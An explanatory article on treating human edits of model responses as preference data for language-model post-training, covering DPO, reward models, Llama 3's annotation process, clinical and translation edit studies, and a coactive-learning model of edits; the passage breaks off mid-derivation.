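# Human-written edits as preference data: when a revised response can be counted as better than the original

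## Edited responses as training pairs: definitions and sources

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens (words and pieces of words) and writes by picking one token after another according to those probabilities. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. In a second stage, called post-training, they train it to answer questions and follow instructions in ways that people tend to approve of. Much of post-training uses preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training on many such pairs is meant to make responses like the chosen ones more likely.

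The labels usually come from people who read both responses and say which is better. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to rank a pair of long answers.

Many organisations already hold texts that a model wrote and a person then edited, with both versions on file, and these look as if they could replace some of that work. Labelling the edited version chosen and the unedited version rejected produces a preference pair at almost no extra cost, although nobody has compared the two texts. The original is the text the person starts from, the revision is the text the person leaves, and an edit pair is the two together with the revision marked as better. People mostly edit to improve a text, but they also edit out of habit, introduce mistakes, and change passages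 that other readers liked. Whether the practice is sound depends on how often edits fail to improve the text and on how wrong labels affect training.

### How a model learns from one text, or from two

The simplest use of a good text is to train the model to reproduce it, which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, a paper on machine translation, give the loss (the number that training pushes down) in essentially this form, for a prompt $x$ and a target text $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$:

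$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{i} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, and the term inside the logarithm is the probability it assigns to the next target token given the prompt and the preceding target tokens. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so the tokens the model was least likely to write have the most influence on training. SFT needs one text per prompt, so it uses the revision from an edit pair and drops the original. Berger and colleagues point out that this also discards the editor's judgment of what was wrong with the original.

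Preference methods keep both texts, and most of them rest on a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the version that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use, every response has a hidden quality score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

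where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give an even chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, three points 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. The formula also leaves room for upsets: some of the time a person will prefer the response with the lower score, and this happens more often the closer the two scores are.

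Nobody can observe these scores directly. A reward model is a second network, often a copy of the language model with a new final layer that puts out a single number, and it learns to estimate the scores from pairs with labels. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

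with the average $\mathbb{E}$ running over the dataset. A pair to which the reward model gives equal scores costs 0.69. If the chosen response leads by two points the cost drops to 0.13, and if it trails by two points the cost is 2.13. Training therefore drives the scores apart in whatever direction the labels point, and nothing in the formula separates a true label from a false one. Once the reward model is ready, developers have the language model write new responses, score them, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

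Rafailov and colleagues found a way to leave out the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the trade-off between score and drift has a known best solution. Take the frozen starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, multiply the probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities again add up to one; the number $\beta$ sets how heavily drift counts. Solving this relation for the score gives

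$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term, which comes from the rescaling, is hard to compute but depends on the prompt alone. Since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, the term cancels. What is left is a loss on the language model itself, the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

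$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each fraction divides a response's current probability by its probability before DPO began. At the start, both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen text and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value that Berger and colleagues use, the expression in brackets rises to 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. The gradient (the direction in which each training step moves the model) pushes the probability of the chosen text up and that of the rejected text down, most strongly for pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order. However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms,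 so it also falls when both texts lose probability, provided the rejected one loses proportionally more.

### What an edit pair is, and what it is not

Suppose a user asks when people first reached the top of Mount Everest, and a model gives this answer:

Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay first reached the summit of Mount Everest on 29 May 1954. They belonged to a British expedition under John Hunt. The climb was very difficult.

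An editor goes over it and leaves this:

> Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay first reached the summit of Mount Everest on 29 May 1953. The climb was very hard.

The editor corrected the date, cut the sentence about the expedition, and changed "difficult" to "hard". The cut will suit a reader who wanted only the date and annoy one who was writing a school essay, while few readers would notice the new word. The edit pair has a single label for all three changes, which marks the revision as better than the original.

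Edit distance roughly measures how much the editor changed by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Counted in characters, the distance is 1 for the new date, 9 for the change from "difficult" to "hard", and 55 for the cut. The new date is the most important correction but the smallest, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to how much it improves the response.

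An edit pair starts with only the original response, which a person then rewrites to improve it. In a comparison, both responses exist before a person who had no part in writing them judges which is better. Berger and colleagues diagram the comparison as two texts leading to a judgement, and the edit as one text and an implied judgement leading to a new text. The label on an edit pair therefore records what the editor set out to do, rather than what a reader concluded after seeing both texts.

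In the standard pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, both responses come from the same model, whereas in an edit pair the model writes one and a person revises it to produce the other. The two texts in an edit pair also share most of their words, which two independent responses rarely do. An edit pair often reflects only one person's judgement. By contrast, in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public set of comparisons, three to five people judged each pair independently, and the compilers used the average of the three judgements that agreed most closely as the label.

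A demonstration is a response that a person writes from scratch. Demonstrations and revisions can be hard to tell apart in a finished dataset, because both pair a chosen human text with a rejected model response. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) presents 5,386 preference pairs, and in 4,899 of them (91%) the accepted answer is an expert's own. That figure does not establish that they are edit pairs. Each prompt has on average 1.05 accepted answers and 2.32 rejected ones, so the same accepted answer is typically paired with responses from two or three different models. Even if an expert began by editing one of those responses, the accepted answer would be a revision of that one only. Compared with the others, it would be a separately written text, with no shared wording to show what the expert objected to.

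With a written critique, a person says what is wrong and leaves the repair to someone else. If a model makes the repair, the result is an AI revision. CH-Wang and colleagues built their data this way. Annotators marked the passages they liked and disliked in a model's response and selected reasons for each; on average they disliked 4.7 passages per response. The same model then rewrote its response one disliked passage at a time, and each pair of consecutive versions became a preference pair. The researchers got 1,303 such pairs from 277 responses. Marking up two responses and ranking them took annotators 455 seconds, only 36 seconds more than ranking alone. CH-Wang and colleagues prefer the method to direct editing by experts partly because editing is hard mental work and difficult to scale. However, no person has chosen the final wording. In the Everest example, a critic could have written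 "check the year" and the model could have changed 1954 to 1955, which is also wrong.

### Four places where edit pairs come from

Some developers commission edits, as NVIDIA, the chip maker, did for the dataset described in *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Three to five annotators read each response and each wrote two to ten sentences of feedback on how helpful it was. The team kept the three pieces of feedback whose overall verdicts agreed best. A separate group then edited the response to act on that feedback and summarized the changes. The team left out responses that most annotators had rated perfectly helpful, because an editor could not meaningfully improve them, and those that most had rated not helpful, because they would have needed complete rewriting. The collection therefore covers the middle of the quality range. It holds 14,461 originals with human revisions.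 A third are answers to general questions, a third are multilingual, a quarter are code, and the rest are science and mathematics.

In that project, edits lengthened general responses by an average of 34 characters and code responses by 782. Wang and colleagues think code responses probably grew more because editors added comments, explanations and handling of unusual cases. NVIDIA used the material mainly to train a model that edits other models' responses. It also built a smaller preference set that pairs good edits with either bad edits that ignored the feedback or unchanged copies of the original, in equal numbers. Only the pairs containing the original are edit pairs in the sense used here.

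Translation agencies and software companies produce edit pairs as a by-product when translators correct machine translations before publication. The corrected version is called a post-edit. Berger and colleagues took their post-edits from public competitions, with 7,000 English–German segments from Wikipedia and 9,290 English–Russian segments from the localisation of Microsoft Office. Translators had left 6.4% of the German segments and 56.7% of the Russian ones unchanged. An unchanged segment cannot serve as a pair because the original and the revision are identical, so a large archive of post-edits may contain far fewer pairs than segments. In *StalePO* (2026), Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, who work on translation at Amazon, mark the post-edit as preferred and the raw machine output as dispreferred. They use 24,000 English–Hindi training examples, filtered for changes of style and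 punctuation, and 10,000 unfiltered English–Turkish ones.

Users of writing and coding tools edit because they need the text themselves. A model drafts an email, the user changes it and sends it, and the product's logs may keep both versions. OpenPipe, which offers fine-tuning as a service, recommends in its product documentation using the draft as the non-preferred output and the version the user saved as the preferred one. It gives the same advice for edits by a customer's own experts. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) see an advantage in the user's motive, since somebody with a stake in the result has reason to edit carefully. Their experiments, though, use simulated users, in tasks adapted from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), where GPT-4 plays the user. The designers of those tasks had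 to ask GPT-4 first whether a draft already suited the user's taste, because it made changes every time they simply told it to edit. Simulations of this kind cannot establish how real users behave.

Edit pairs can also come from texts that were already public, such as successive versions of an encyclopedia article or a dataset that volunteers corrected. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus et al., 2024) describes a large example of the second kind, built with volunteers in 119 countries. Contributors could write a new prompt and answer in their own language, or improve an existing prompt, its answer, or both. The second task, called re-annotation, produced 65,270 of the 204,114 entries in the finished dataset. Two-thirds of those (43,641) were revisions of another volunteer's work. The rest were revisions of machine translations, entries from older instruction datasets, or datasets that the project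 had converted into prompts and answers using templates.

The Aya project did not set out to collect preference data, and several of its features make its re-annotations awkward to use that way. Volunteers could change the prompt along with the answer, so the old and new answers may not respond to the same question. Anyone building edit pairs would have to drop those cases or check them by hand. Volunteers earned one point on a public leaderboard for rating an entry, one for editing its prompt and one for editing its answer. The guidelines urged them to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, and answers were 25% longer on average after editing, or 40% longer where the original was another volunteer's. To avoid near-duplicates, Singh and colleagues released a re-annotation only if the edit distance, summed over prompt and answer, was at least five characters. The rule is sensible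 for that purpose but an odd filter for preference data. Correcting only the year in the Everest answer would give an edit distance of 1, so the correction would not appear, whereas a revision that left the wrong year and changed "difficult" to "hard" would have passed.

### The editing step in Llama 3

Meta combined comparison and editing when it trained Llama 3, the family of language models it released in 2024. At each turn of a conversation, annotators saw two responses, each from a different model. They chose the better one and rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. Meta then encouraged them to improve the chosen response, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to fix and having it rewrite the response. Some prompts therefore had three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the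 rejected one last.

The three-way order rests on two kinds of evidence. A person compared the chosen response with the rejected one and graded the difference. The edited response is ranked above both because somebody set out to improve the chosen one, though nobody had to compare the two. This is the edit-pair assumption. The word "edited" also covers both responses that a person rewrote and responses that the model rewrote after feedback, which are AI revisions even though a person prompted them.

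Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data it had gathered over several rounds, including the edited responses, after removing samples whose responses were similar. Each training example put a prompt and its two or three responses, in shuffled order, in a single row. The usual practice is to give each response its own row, but in Meta's tests the single row made training more efficient with no loss of accuracy. For DPO, Meta set $\beta$ to 0.1 and mainly used the most recent batches of preference data, collected with the best models of the previous rounds, so that the training texts would resemble what the current model writes. Meta did not specify whether DPO used the edited response as the chosen text or only the winner of the comparison.

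Both kinds of training filtered samples by strength of preference. Meta kept samples in which the annotator had graded the chosen response as significantly better or better, and discarded samples with similar responses. "Similar" could mean close in quality, since the rule appears alongside the grades, or close in wording. A lightly edited response is close in wording to the chosen response it came from, and often close in quality too, but it had no grade relative to the chosen response that a filter could use. In the Everest example, a filter on wording would remove a revision that corrected only the year, because it differs from the original by one digit, even though it is plainly better.

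For questions about images, Meta made the editing step optional. Annotators compared two responses on a seven-point scale and could then correct inaccuracies in the one they chose. Meta included the step because image tasks leave little tolerance for inaccurate statements, but did not require it because of a trade-off between volume and quality, presumably because time spent editing could have gone into another comparison. The image reward model used the same order of edited, chosen and rejected. Annotators could also edit a model's draft when they wrote examples for supervised fine-tuning on images, but there only the revision was used for training, as a target to imitate.

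In the same image work, Meta also made pairs by having a language model insert small errors, such as a wrong object or a calculation mistake, into good answers from its fine-tuning data. The altered answer became the rejected response and the original became the chosen one. An edited response can therefore be either the chosen or the rejected one in a preference pair, depending on whether the edit was meant to improve it or make it worse.

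### Developers' reports since 2024

ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, similarly combined ranking and editing for a model that works with images and text. According to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), annotators ranked several responses on a five-step scale and then picked one that needed only minimal editing to correct or improve it. The stated purpose was to add variety, since a handful of samples from a model may not contain a really good answer and a small edit can supply one. The response they picked need not be the one they ranked first, which is the one Meta's annotators edited.

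The report cautions against using edits that make a response worse. It cites several studies in which preference data with deliberately planted errors generalised badly, because the reward model learned the patterns that set edited responses apart from originals rather than how to recognise quality. The warning concerns deliberate errors, and the same developers use human corrections without apparent worry. But human revisions can have patterns of their own. The Aya answers grew by a quarter under editing, and a reward model trained on pairs like those could lower its loss for many of them by scoring the longer text higher.

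In 2025, NVIDIA kept comparisons and edits separate. Several independent judges assessed each comparison in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, while the edits that Wang and colleagues collected were used mostly to train a model to edit. In Amazon's September 2026 work, Dhaipule and colleagues use translators' post-edits as the chosen texts, with no comparison stage. The originals came from older translation systems, and the newer model being trained may already write better translations than the post-edits. Meta tried to avoid this problem by using recent batches.

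## Why an edit is taken as a preference, and where that reasoning can fail

Everyone who trains on edit pairs makes the same inference: a person changed this text, so the new version is better. Misra and colleagues state it outright, writing that a user's edit implies a preference for the edited version. It seems almost too obvious to need an argument. Written out in full, though, it rests on four premises:

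1. The editor changed the text because of a fault in it.
2. The edit succeeded by the editor's own standard.
3. That standard is the one the model should learn.
4. The whole response improved, and not only the edited passage.

Each of them can be tested on the Everest answer, whose editor corrected 1954 to 1953, cut a sentence about John Hunt's expedition, and changed "difficult" to "hard".

### A fault in the original

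The editor changed the year because the original date was wrong. Misra and colleagues assume that edits are generally like this. In their view, users edit because the response is deficient, and the more they edit, the more deficient it was. Berger and colleagues similarly reason that the machine translations in their data must have contained errors, or nobody would have needed to correct them. The change from "difficult" to "hard" doesn't fit this reasoning, because nothing was wrong with "difficult". The editor may like short words, or may have retyped the sentence without much thought.

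Editors also add information that was not in the model's inputs. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) used records of 30,000 patient visits to study how clinicians edit medical notes drafted by a commercial AI product. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that the model's inputs do not support. A doctor may have noticed something during the examination without mentioning it aloud, or spoken to a colleague afterwards. Such additions are often true and improve the note, but they don't reveal a fault in the draft that training could correct, because no model could have written them from the same inputs.

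### Success by the editor's own standard

Suppose the original response gives the correct date for the first ascent of Everest, 29 May 1953, and the editor changes it to 2 June, the day the news appeared in the London papers. The editor wanted the date of the ascent, so the revision is worse by the editor's own standard. Yet the edit pair looks like a successful correction, with one small change to a date and the revision marked as chosen.

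An edit only has to improve a response to count as a preference. Misra and colleagues point out that a user may stop after partly repairing a response, leaving a text that is still far from the best one. This is a problem for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the half-repaired text. The preference label is still correct, because it only ranks the revision above the original. If the Everest editor had fixed the year but missed a misspelled name, the revision would still be the better of the two.

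### Whose standard the model learns

Every reader of the Everest answer wants the right year, so we can assume they share the editor's preference for that correction. They may not all want the details about the expedition removed. Removing them made sense if the editor needed a photo caption, but a model trained on many such pairs would learn to leave out background even for people who want it.

Jeong and colleagues call edits "global" if they would improve the model for clinicians in general, and "personal" if they reflect one clinician's habits, such as using bullet points or abbreviations, or listing a patient's problems in a certain order. Even experts find it hard to tell the two apart. Three nurse practitioners each judged the same 25 edits and agreed unanimously on 16. An automatic classifier built on GPT-5.5 matched the experts' consensus on 13 of the 25, about the rate expected by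 chance.

Additions that the inputs do not support cause a more serious mismatch. A clinician wants a complete note about the patient, but a model should write only what it has evidence for, since a model that imitates the clinician's extra sentences will make some up. Because real clinical edits are not public, Jeong and colleagues simulated them to measure the effect. Three small open models drafted hospital summaries from patients' earlier notes, and GPT-5.5 edited each draft toward the summary a clinician had written for that patient. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its edited drafts.

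The fine-tuned models included more of what clinicians had thought worth recording, but they also made more claims that the earlier notes did not support. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. When nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays, they judged the original model's summaries better supported in eight. Undoing the unsupported edits before training mostly fixed this, and the resulting summaries were at least as well supported as the original model's in nine of the ten stays. The simulation may somewhat overstate the problem, since the hospital archive lacks some of the information that the clinicians had. Jeong and colleagues trained only on the revisions, but in preference training the same unsupported additions would be part of the responses marked as preferred.

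### One passage or the whole response

If the editor changes only the year, the whole answer improves because every other word stays the same. This is less certain when parts of a text depend on one another. Suppose the original answer gave the date as 1954 and also said that the ascent came two years after the Swiss attempts of 1952. The answer was wrong but consistent. If the editor corrects the date to 1953 but overlooks the other statement, the answer contradicts itself and a reader can't tell which figure to trust. The response as a whole may then be no better than the original, even though the edited sentence is.

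More often the problem is that a useful change and a regrettable one share a label, as the changed year and the deleted sentence may in the Everest revision. Jeong and colleagues address this by splitting a revision into "atomic edits", each the smallest change that a single intention explains. A language model finds and classifies the atomic edits, and the researchers then undo the kinds they do not want. The Everest revision contains three atomic edits, and they could keep the changed year while restoring the sentence about the expedition. The weakness of this method is that nobody has approved the resulting mixture, since the editor approved the revision as a whole.

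### Preferences "by construction"

The best argument for trusting edit pairs comes from Berger and colleagues, who describe post-edits as reliable preferences "by construction". Someone who compares two plausible translations has to weigh fluency, faithfulness, formality and terminology against one another, and could choose either. A post-editor reads one translation, finds something wrong with it, and writes a version she would rather see published. Leaving the translation alone would have been less work, so her change is evidence of what she wanted, much as economists treat a purchase as evidence of what the buyer values. Berger and colleagues call these preferences deterministic, whereas the Bradley–Terry model always leaves some chance that the lower-scored option is preferred.

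They contrast post-edits with pairwise comparisons, which they describe as less reliable than 5-point ratings in machine translation. They cite Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, but its results are more equivocal than their summary suggests. The researchers took 400 pairs of English translations of German sentences from TED talks. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time from "very bad" to "very good", while 14 others saw them in pairs and picked the better one or declared no preference. The researchers repeated some items to check whether each person judged them consistently.

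The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance alone would produce:

| Agreement | 5-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters, all data | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, after adjusting for harsh and generous raters | 0.28 | no such adjustment |
| Between raters, without the least consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Between raters, without the most disputed translations | 0.32 | 0.35 |
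| Raters with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Ratings and comparisons are equally reliable on the raw data. Ratings become more reliable than comparisons after an adjustment for harsh and generous raters, which both filtered figures for ratings also include. Their lead is clear only when the researchers also drop the people who contradicted themselves most, which left 8 of the 16 raters in one task and 5 of the 14 in the other. When the researchers drop disputed translations instead, comparisons are slightly more reliable. People were also more consistent with themselves when they compared, although with so few raters the difference could be due to chance. Kreutzer and colleagues call the reliability of the two methods "comparable". A later overview, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), gives only the figures 0.51 and 0.39 and notes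 that they come after filtering. Berger and colleagues' summary fits those two figures better than it fits the whole table.

For edit pairs, the low agreement under both methods matters more than which method scored higher. The participants were fluent in both languages, and the researchers had picked pairs that differed as much as possible on an automatic measure of quality, yet participants agreed only a little more than chance would predict. If comparisons are that noisy, another source of preferences would be welcome. However, nobody in the experiment edited anything, so its figures cannot show that editors are more reliable. Edit pairs look perfectly consistent because the revision is always labeled as chosen, even when several translators edit the same sentence in incompatible ways.

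Kreutzer and colleagues also report that comparisons were hardest when the two translations were similar and both contained errors. An original and its revision are usually similar too. This could favor editing, since the editor knows exactly what changed and a later reader might struggle to find it. But the difference may also be hard to find because it doesn't matter much. The argument from construction provides no way to tell which interpretation is right, because it involves no reader apart from the editor.

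The argument proves only that the editor intended to improve the response. Berger and colleagues write that editors "know that it should be better", but an edit can fall short of that expectation. The editor who replaced 29 May with 2 June also saw an apparent fault, preferred the new version and took the trouble to write it, yet made the answer worse. Professional translators presumably succeed at most of their corrections, and training on post-edits raised Berger and colleagues' translation scores, which suggests that many of the labels were right. But this is evidence of the editors' skill. Pairing an edit with its original does not guarantee that the edit is better, and the editors' skill has no bearing on whether the model should share their standard.

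### How much trouble an edit is worth

Even the evidence of intent depends on the editor having been free to leave the text alone. A simple model makes this precise. Let the gain be the improvement that a person expects from an edit, in points of quality, and let $k$ be the smallest gain for which the person will take the trouble. The person edits only if

$$\text{expected gain} > k$$

Someone using a writing tool edits only when the improvement is worth the time, so they may leave a slightly clumsy email as it is if it's good enough to send. An annotator paid to change something may make edits that don't improve the text, or even make it worse, because the payment makes up for the effort.

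In a hypothetical set of 100 drafts, 40 have nothing to improve, so the expected gain from editing them is 0. Another 30 would gain half a point from a small repair, 20 would gain 1.5 points from a more important one, and the last 10 would gain 3 points from the correction of a serious error. One edit in five also goes wrong, through a slip or a false correction, and loses 2 points.

| Editor | $k$ | Drafts edited | Revision better | No difference | Revision worse | Correct labels |
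|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product user | 1 | 30 | 26 | 0 | 4 | 87% |
| Annotator who makes every improvement, however small | 0 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 83% |
| Annotator who must change every draft | −0.5 | 100 | 50 | 32 | 18 | 50% |

The user edits only the 30 drafts where the gain is 1.5 or 3 points. When an edit worth 3 points goes wrong, the revision is still a point better than the draft, so all ten of those labels are right. The same mistake in an edit worth 1.5 points makes the revision worse than the draft, which accounts for the four wrong labels. If the threshold is lowered to zero, the user also makes the half-point edits. Most of these succeed, but many of the correct labels then record small differences that a reader might not notice.

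The annotator who must change every draft produces 50 correct pairs, almost twice the user's 26. But half of that annotator's labels are wrong or meaningless, and the trainer cannot tell which half. The 40 edits to drafts that needed none produced 32 pairs in which the two texts are equally good and 8 in which the revision is worse.

Editors sometimes change a text because they were told to. For *Decoupling Content and Expression* (2025), five annotators from a specialized company each revised 50 AI-written texts under instructions to alter more than half of the content by swapping in synonyms, changing the syntax and rearranging paragraphs. Another annotator checked a tenth of the texts to make sure that the meaning had survived. The edits suit their purpose, which was to test software that detects AI-written text, but they would be nearly worthless as preference data because the editors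 had to change good and bad passages alike. The Aya project's leaderboard had a milder effect. It gave a point for every edited answer, which encouraged people to edit answers with smaller faults. Payment need not have this effect. The editors that Wang and colleagues hired worked from other annotators' written feedback, so in most cases someone had already described a fault before the editing began.

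The threshold for making an edit also differs between people. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners that included 141 users of AI note-taking, 41% reported correcting nearly all of the notes and 16% reported correcting a tenth of them or fewer. Some of that gap may come from how well the software works for each doctor, but some is probably temperament. A dataset that pools edits from many users will therefore lean toward the tastes of those who edit most readily.

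A high threshold for editing makes it more likely that the editor saw a real fault and that the edit fixed it, but it doesn't make the editor's standard the right one for the model. The clinicians in Jeong and colleagues' records were busy and had no reason to edit for its own sake, yet nearly half of the notes they edited contained changes that the model could not have derived from its inputs. If anything, a fact that only the doctor knows is especially worth stopping to add.

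### What an unedited response means

In the example above, the product user left 70 drafts unedited. Forty were fine and the other 30 each had a fault too small to be worth fixing, so taking the absence of an edit as a sign of quality would be wrong for more than four in ten of them. Misra and colleagues come close to doing this in one of their training methods, which uses edit distance to measure how deficient a response was. An unedited response gets a distance of zero, the best possible score, whether it was excellent or only tolerable.

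The example also assumes that the user reads every draft carefully, which is unlikely. Clinicians surveyed for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported checking on average 70% of the content that AI tools drafted for them, and those who trusted the tools more tended to check less. An unedited passage may therefore be one that nobody checked, although the survey does not establish that unchecked passages went into patients' records unchanged.

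Other drafts stay unedited because nobody uses them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 health professionals in a large New York health system, where software drafted a reply to every patient message. Overall use of the drafts was 19.4%, and 80% of the messages received no reply. In a log that recorded only edits, the ignored drafts would look the same as drafts sent unchanged.

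Even people who read the text miss errors. In a trial described in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians wrote discharge notes using AI drafts. One draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the physicians removed the passage, but the least experienced left it in. If that physician changed anything else in the draft, the edited note would become the chosen text in a preference pair, with the invented procedure still in it.

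A response can also be too bad to edit. *RAGAPHENE* (2025) describes an annotation tool for reviewing conversations between a user and a question-answering system. Reviewers can accept a conversation as it is, accept it with edits, or reject it if the repairs would be too extensive. Without the option to reject, they might leave the worst conversations unedited, just as they would the flawless ones.

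The option to accept is just as useful, because it turns the absence of an edit into a judgement. *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions* (Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) builds the difference between confirmed and unreviewed responses into its method for deciding which responses to send to an editor. Editors either confirm or change each response they receive. Responses that never reach an editor have no label, and the operator of a running system cannot know how many of them an editor would have changed. The Russian segments that translators left alone in Berger and colleagues' data probably count as confirmed, since a translator's job is to read every segment. An unedited response in a product log is closer to missing data. Even confirmation shows only that the editor saw no improvement large enough to be worth the trouble.

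## A mathematical model of editing as choice

Editors stop halfway, leave small faults alone and sometimes make a text worse. A theory of edit pairs has to allow for this and still show when training on the pairs works. An older approach, from research on search engines, requires only that edits help enough on average. A newer one, developed for language models, treats editing as partly random and derives the Bradley–Terry formula from that assumption.

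### Feedback that is only somewhat better

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) describes a system and a user who work toward the same goal. In each round $t$, the system receives a context $x_t$, such as a search query, and presents an object $y_t$, such as a ranking of web pages. The user judges objects by a quality score $U(x,y)$ that the system never sees, and responds with an object $\bar y_t$ that scores higher but is usually not the best possible. In one example, a person corrects parts of a machine-translated web page, so the original and corrected translations are in effect an edit pair.

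To measure how much the user's version helps, let $y_t^*$ be the best possible object. Feedback is "$\alpha$-informative" if

$$U(x_t,\bar y_t) - U(x_t,y_t) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big[U(x_t,y_t^*) - U(x_t,y_t)\big] - \xi_t$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1, and the slack $\xi_t$ makes up the difference in rounds where the user falls short. Suppose the original scores 4 points and the best possible text scores 10, so there are 6 points to gain. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, an editor who raises the score to 7 meets the condition exactly. An editor who lowers it to 3 misses by 4 points, so the slack is 4. An editor who leaves the text alone because the repair isn't worth the trouble has a slack of 3. With enough slack any edit satisfies the condition, so it measures how bad the edits are without assuming that they are good.

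The learning algorithm, called the preference perceptron, describes every object by a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, its features, and assumes that quality is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights $w_*$. The system presents the object that its current weights $w_t$ score highest. It then adds the features of the user's version to the weights and subtracts the features of its own:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(x_t,\bar y_t) - \phi(x_t,y_t)$$

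Whatever the two versions have in common cancels, so only the change affects the weights. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove a limit on the regret, which is the average amount by which the system's objects fall short of the best possible ones over $T$ rounds:

$$\text{REG}_T \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t \;+\; \frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

Here $R$ is the largest size a feature list can have and $\lVert w_*\rVert$ is the size of the true weights. The second term halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples. The first term is the average slack divided by $\alpha$, and more data does not reduce it. If one edit in ten has a slack of 4 and the others have none, the average slack is 0.4. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the first term is 0.8, so the system is not guaranteed to get closer than 0.8 points to the best possible quality, however long it learns.

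The proof depends on the system always presenting the object it currently rates highest. This keeps the weights from growing faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so the improvements users make over $T$ rounds add up to at most $2R\lVert w_*\rVert\sqrt{T}$, and the average improvement must shrink as $T$ grows. Apart from slack, each improvement covers at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the distance to the best object, so the average distance must shrink too.

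As evidence that ordinary behavior can supply such feedback, Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 students who answered ten questions using Google. They moved the results that a student had clicked to the top of the list and scored the old and new lists with relevance judgments from five assessors. The new list was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. Most of the remaining lists were unchanged. These results are encouraging, but they may not carry over to edited text, because a reordered list is much simpler than a rewritten paragraph.

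*Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (2011) had already presented the same algorithm and bound, and *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) extends them to robot movements. Applying them to language models is harder because no one has listed features whose weighted sum gives the quality of a text. The proof also covers a system that learns from corrections to its own current output, but developers often train on archived corrections to an older model's output. Misra and colleagues, whose theory is specifically about language models, do not cite coactive learning and write that they know of no earlier theory of edits.

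### The balance equation

Misra and colleagues describe the user by a probability distribution $q(y' \mid x,y)$. It gives the chance that a user who receives the response $y$ to the prompt $x$ leaves the text $y'$, and it includes the chance of changing nothing. The originals come from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The cost of a response is the edit distance $\Delta$ that the user can be expected to put in:

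$$c(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim q(\cdot \mid x,y)}\big[\Delta(y,y')\big]$$

A good response, on this definition, is one that users hardly change. With the negative cost as the quality score, the ideal model is the one that DPO also aims for:

$$\pi_*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}$$

The central assumption, which Misra and colleagues call the balance equation, connects this ideal model to the user's behavior:

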